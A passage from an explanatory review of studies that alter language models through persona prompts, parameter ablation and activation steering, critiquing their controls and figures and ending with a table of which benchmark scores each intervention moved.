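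The models were given a 300-item personality questionnaire to check that the prompts worked. The low, medium and high prompts moved the scores towards 1, 3 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is weaker evidence of a changed trait than it would be in a person, because a model whose prompt describes it as extremely lazy can infer from that description how to rate "I get chores done right away".

The effects on benchmarks ranged from wide to fairly selective:

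- Low conscientiousness cost GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick between 20 and 40 percentage points on safety tests and also lowered their MMLU scores substantially.
- High extraversion lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.6 to 9.4 points in the same three models, with little effect on MMLU.
- A combination of low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered scores on everyday moral questions by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, while MMLU fell by less than 3.

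Fitz and colleagues conclude that personality is largely independent of capability. Their result for the combined prompt supports this, but their result for the low-conscientiousness prompt does not. If the prompts really turned traits up and down, the combined prompt should have hurt MMLU scores at least as much, because it also includes low conscientiousness, but it didn't. A simpler explanation is that the models were following the wording. A prompt that consists only of words like "careless" and "negligent" may act as an instruction to answer badly, and adding many words about being unkind and anxious may dilute that instruction. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one style of prompt and that small changes in wording can shift scores a great deal.

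The models' scores would return as soon as someone deleted the persona description, so the description had changed a propensity without removing any knowledge. Fitz and colleagues list WMDP among the scores that fell with low conscientiousness, and WMDP includes the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used. A careless persona and a filtered training set can therefore both lower a model's WMDP score, but only filtering keeps the model from knowing the answers.

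The fourth premise has some support for propensities. A prompt can make a model behave worse on moral questions while leaving its general knowledge almost unchanged. A developer could also use a prompt to improve behavior, by telling the model to be even-handed, but only while the developer controls the prompt. The evidence that prompts can change propensities separately from knowledge would be stronger with more controls, since MMLU is only one test and its multiple-choice format gives a model little room to show a personality.

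### Disabling the parameters behind an ability

One objection to Thomson's theory of many small skills was that brain damage sometimes destroys a single ability. Researchers can attempt the equivalent in a language model. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, chose ten abilities based on research into human intelligence, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge. For each ability, they

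1. had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions that were meant to require it;
2. used those questions to estimate how important each parameter in the network was;
3. set the most important 1.024% of parameters to zero, counting only those in the layers that process each word separately;
4. ran the damaged model on ten ordinary benchmarks.

The importance of a parameter θ is |∂L/∂θ × θ|, where L is the model's error on the questions. The derivative says how fast the error changes as the parameter changes, so multiplying it by θ gives a rough estimate of how much the error would change if θ became zero. The effect of the damage on a benchmark is the ability impact score:

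AIS = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

If a model drops from 75% to 65% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the AIS is 10/50, or 0.2.

Ten human reviewers matched the questions to the intended abilities 92% of the time, so the questions look reasonable, but the damage was not very selective. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling "quantitative reasoning" gave an AIS of 0.06 on GSM8K's word problems, lower than disabling "long-term knowledge" (0.09) or "analogical reasoning" (0.08). All ten kinds of damage gave scores between 0.02 and 0.04 on HellaSwag, and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a set of basic programming tasks. The choice of benchmark alone accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among the 100 published scores.

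Kim and colleagues take this to mean that most benchmarks draw on several abilities. They may be right, but the results would look much the same if each kind of damage made the model a little worse at everything and lowered scores more on harder or more fragile tests. Two controls would help distinguish these explanations, but Kim and colleagues report neither. Zeroing a random 1.024% of the same parameters would show how much harm comes from damage of that size alone. Testing each damaged model on all ten sets of diagnostic questions would show whether it lost the intended ability more than the other nine. Roland and colleagues did make the second kind of comparison, using their story topics, and each model did much worse on the topics it had lost than on the one it kept.

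Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. For NQ-Open, a quiz without answer options, the accuracies in one part of the paper imply an AIS of 0.33 for contextual recall and 0.24 for quantitative reasoning, but the main table lists 0.09 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other models and found an average similarity of 0.64 between profiles, where 1 means identical. By their formula, two profiles of random numbers would typically score at least 0.85. The profiles therefore provide little evidence that the same ability has a similar role in different models.

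The method could still work with better controls, but its results so far don't show that it can disable deductive reasoning, or any of the other nine abilities, without affecting the rest of the model.

### Pushing on a concept inside the network

A gentler way to intervene is to change a model's activations while it runs. Activations are the few thousand numbers that represent the text so far at each layer of a language model. Researchers often find that a concept such as trust corresponds to a direction, a pattern they can add to the activations to make related words more likely. They can find a direction by subtracting the average activations on neutral text from the average on text that expresses the concept, or by training a probe, a simple classifier that tells the two kinds of text apart.

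Adding the pattern doesn't always work. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why by splitting its effect into three parts. For a small push, the change in the total probability of the concept's words is approximately

σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Here v is the pattern, and J converts a change in activations into changes in the model's scores for every possible next word. The list r has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. Both the correlation and the standard deviations σₚ weight each word by its current probability.

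The first part, capacity, is how much the push changes the model's output overall. The second, responsiveness, is how much room the text leaves for the concept's probability to change. Because r contains only ones and zeros, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when P is 50% and 0.01 when P is 0.01%, so the same push has one-fiftieth of the effect in the second case. The third, alignment, runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the push favours the concept's words over all others.

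Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect was 84% smaller in the bottom quarter of cases for capacity than in the top quarter, and 95% smaller for responsiveness. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that pushing towards a concept made its words less likely.

Their simplest example is the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They pushed towards "green" at different points in the text and measured how likely the model was to continue with that word. Capacity was highest at the last word, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing at the earlier word had 3.2 times as much effect as pushing at the last word.

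The best direction for a concept also changes from one text to another. In most of the models, a concept's best directions in two different texts had a similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction taken from another text had at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction for the text itself. Shafran and Geva conclude that a direction has no fixed causal strength, because its effect depends on the text and on the rest of the network's computation.

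They also found that a probe can be good at recognising a concept but poor at steering the model's text towards it. Ordinary probes recognised concepts with a median accuracy of 93.8%. When the team restricted the probes to directions with high capacity, accuracy fell only to 90.4%, and the probes became better at steering the text, by 17% to 118% depending on the model. Some of what an ordinary probe uses to recognise a concept therefore has little influence on what the model writes, and the developer's factor score may have the same weakness.

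### Why a direction is not a factor

A direction for persuasion inside a model, if someone found one, would be a different kind of thing from the persuasiveness factor. A factor describes differences between models, and each model has a single position on it, such as the developer's 1.8. A direction belongs to one model, and activity along it can change with every word. The numbers that make up a direction in Llama also have no meaning in Qwen, because each network develops its own internal representations during training.

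A factor and a direction can each exist without the other. If every model in the table had an equally effective direction for flattery, flattery would not vary between models, so factor analysis could not find it. Conversely, some models might persuade better because they know more facts, write faster and refuse less often. Their persuasion scores could then form a factor even if none of the models had a direction for persuasion.

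The concepts Shafran and Geva studied are also much narrower than the abilities in a factor analysis. They measured whether a model became more likely to use certain words, and a model can talk more about trust without people trusting it more.

To connect the two levels, the developer could find a direction in each of several models, push along it by different amounts, and apply the proportionality test to the results. If the persuasion scores passed and the control scores stayed steady, the direction would be a good candidate for a cause of the factor. The same result in models from different families would strengthen the evidence considerably. Because a direction's effect depends heavily on the text, the developer would probably need to adjust the push during the conversation. A fixed pattern might change scores on one test but not another.

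### What moved and what stayed

In the table below, a general trait affects nearly every test, a broad one affects a family of tests such as reasoning or safety, and a narrow one affects a single subject, skill or format. "What stayed" covers only what the researchers tested. The interventions that left most other scores unchanged targeted something narrow, and broader interventions usually changed more than intended. The combined personality prompt comes closest to changing a broad trait without changing others, but it affected the models' behavior rather than their capabilities.

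| Intervention | What moved | What stayed | Level of trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation in pretraining | Nearly every capability benchmark | Little | General |
| Filtering hazardous biology | Answers from memory about that biology | Other subjects, common sense, use of facts in the prompt | Narrow (knowledge) |
| Filtering medicine | Medical exams and advice | Biology, other sciences and non-science subjects, on multiple-choice tests | Narrow (knowledge) |
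| Circuit breaking | Hazardous biology, even with the facts in the prompt | General benchmarks | Narrow, and easily undone |
| Switching off a module | The module's subject | Other subjects, almost entirely | Narrow (knowledge) |
| Fine-tuning on word problems | Word problems | Large-number arithmetic, code | Narrow |
| Fine-tuning on code | Code, word problems | Film reviews | Narrow, with some elicitation |
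| Fine-tuning on instructions | Instruction following, and mathematics slightly in two of four models | Most reasoning and knowledge tests | Narrow or broad, since nobody tested new instructions |
| Fine-tuning a small model on plans | Puzzles in familiar domains | Puzzles in new domains | Narrow |
| Prompting for facts and evidence | Political opinions | Signing of petitions | Narrow |
| Prompting for low conscientiousness | Safety tests and MMLU | Nothing clearly | General (propensity) |
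| Prompting for a hostile, careless and anxious personality | Safety tests | MMLU, within 3 points | Broad (propensity) |
| Zeroing the parameters tied to an ability | Most benchmarks, by small amounts | Nothing clearly | General, if anything |
| Pushing along a concept's direction | Words related to the concept, in some texts | Abilities not tested | Narrow |
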